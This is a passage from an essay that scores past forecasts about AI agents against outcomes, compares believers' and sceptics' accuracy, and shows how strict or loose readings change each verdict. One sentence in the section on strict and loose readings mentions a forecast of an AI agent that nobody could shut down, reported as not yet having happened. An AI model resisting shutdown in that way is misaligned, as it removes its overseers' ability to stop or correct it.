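Eight of the forecasts in the table predicted that something would happen, had a date that has passed, and have a reasonably clear verdict. Five were premature, two were right and Weil's was partly right. These results don't show that forecasts about agents are usually wrong, because people tend to go back and check only the bold ones. People remember Herd's post and Altman's essay because they were striking, but hardly anyone quotes Mowshowitz's correct prediction that AutoGPT would stay limited. Many people who expected little from AutoGPT presumably never wrote that down.

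A record kept from the start is a better guide to how often forecasts usually fail. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own yearly forecasts, made between 2018 and 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A third of them failed, compared with five of the eight forecasts about agents. The report's forecasts cover all of AI and come from one publication, so they cannot give the true failure rate for forecasts about agents, but they suggest that a list of famous forecasts exaggerates how often forecasters fail.

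The selection might also exaggerate the difference between believers and sceptics. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined a tournament that began in 2022 with 169 participants. It found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Over a year or two, a person's general view of AI seems to be a poor guide to how accurate their forecasts will be.

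### Strict and loose readings

A critic could also say that whether a vague forecast was right depends on how one reads it. This is true of four of the same eight. On a loose reading, Herd was right because many people were already using AgentGPT in 2023, Norvig was right because people could buy a Rabbit R1, and Weil was right because ChatGPT sometimes managed a booking. Only three of the eight are then premature, namely Siqi Chen's forecast and Mowshowitz's forecasts of economic effects and of an agent that nobody could shut down. On a strict reading, which requires agents to do the work reliably, seven of the eight are premature, even Brockman's forecast of a year of agents.

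The same standard, however, has to apply to the sceptics. If Claude Code is enough to make 2025 the year of agents, then Willison's forecast that agents would not happen was wrong. If only a digital employee counts, Willison was right and Brockman was wrong.

Using numbers reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. The AI Futures Project found that time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of one *AI 2027* trajectory, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one it had originally published, which contained an error. Its overall figure also depends on the method, since averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75% instead of 65%. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 were about computing power. One reader objected that the scenario never defined how often "frequently" updated models would change. The reader had imagined retraining every day or week, while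 the group gave itself credit for a new version every few months.
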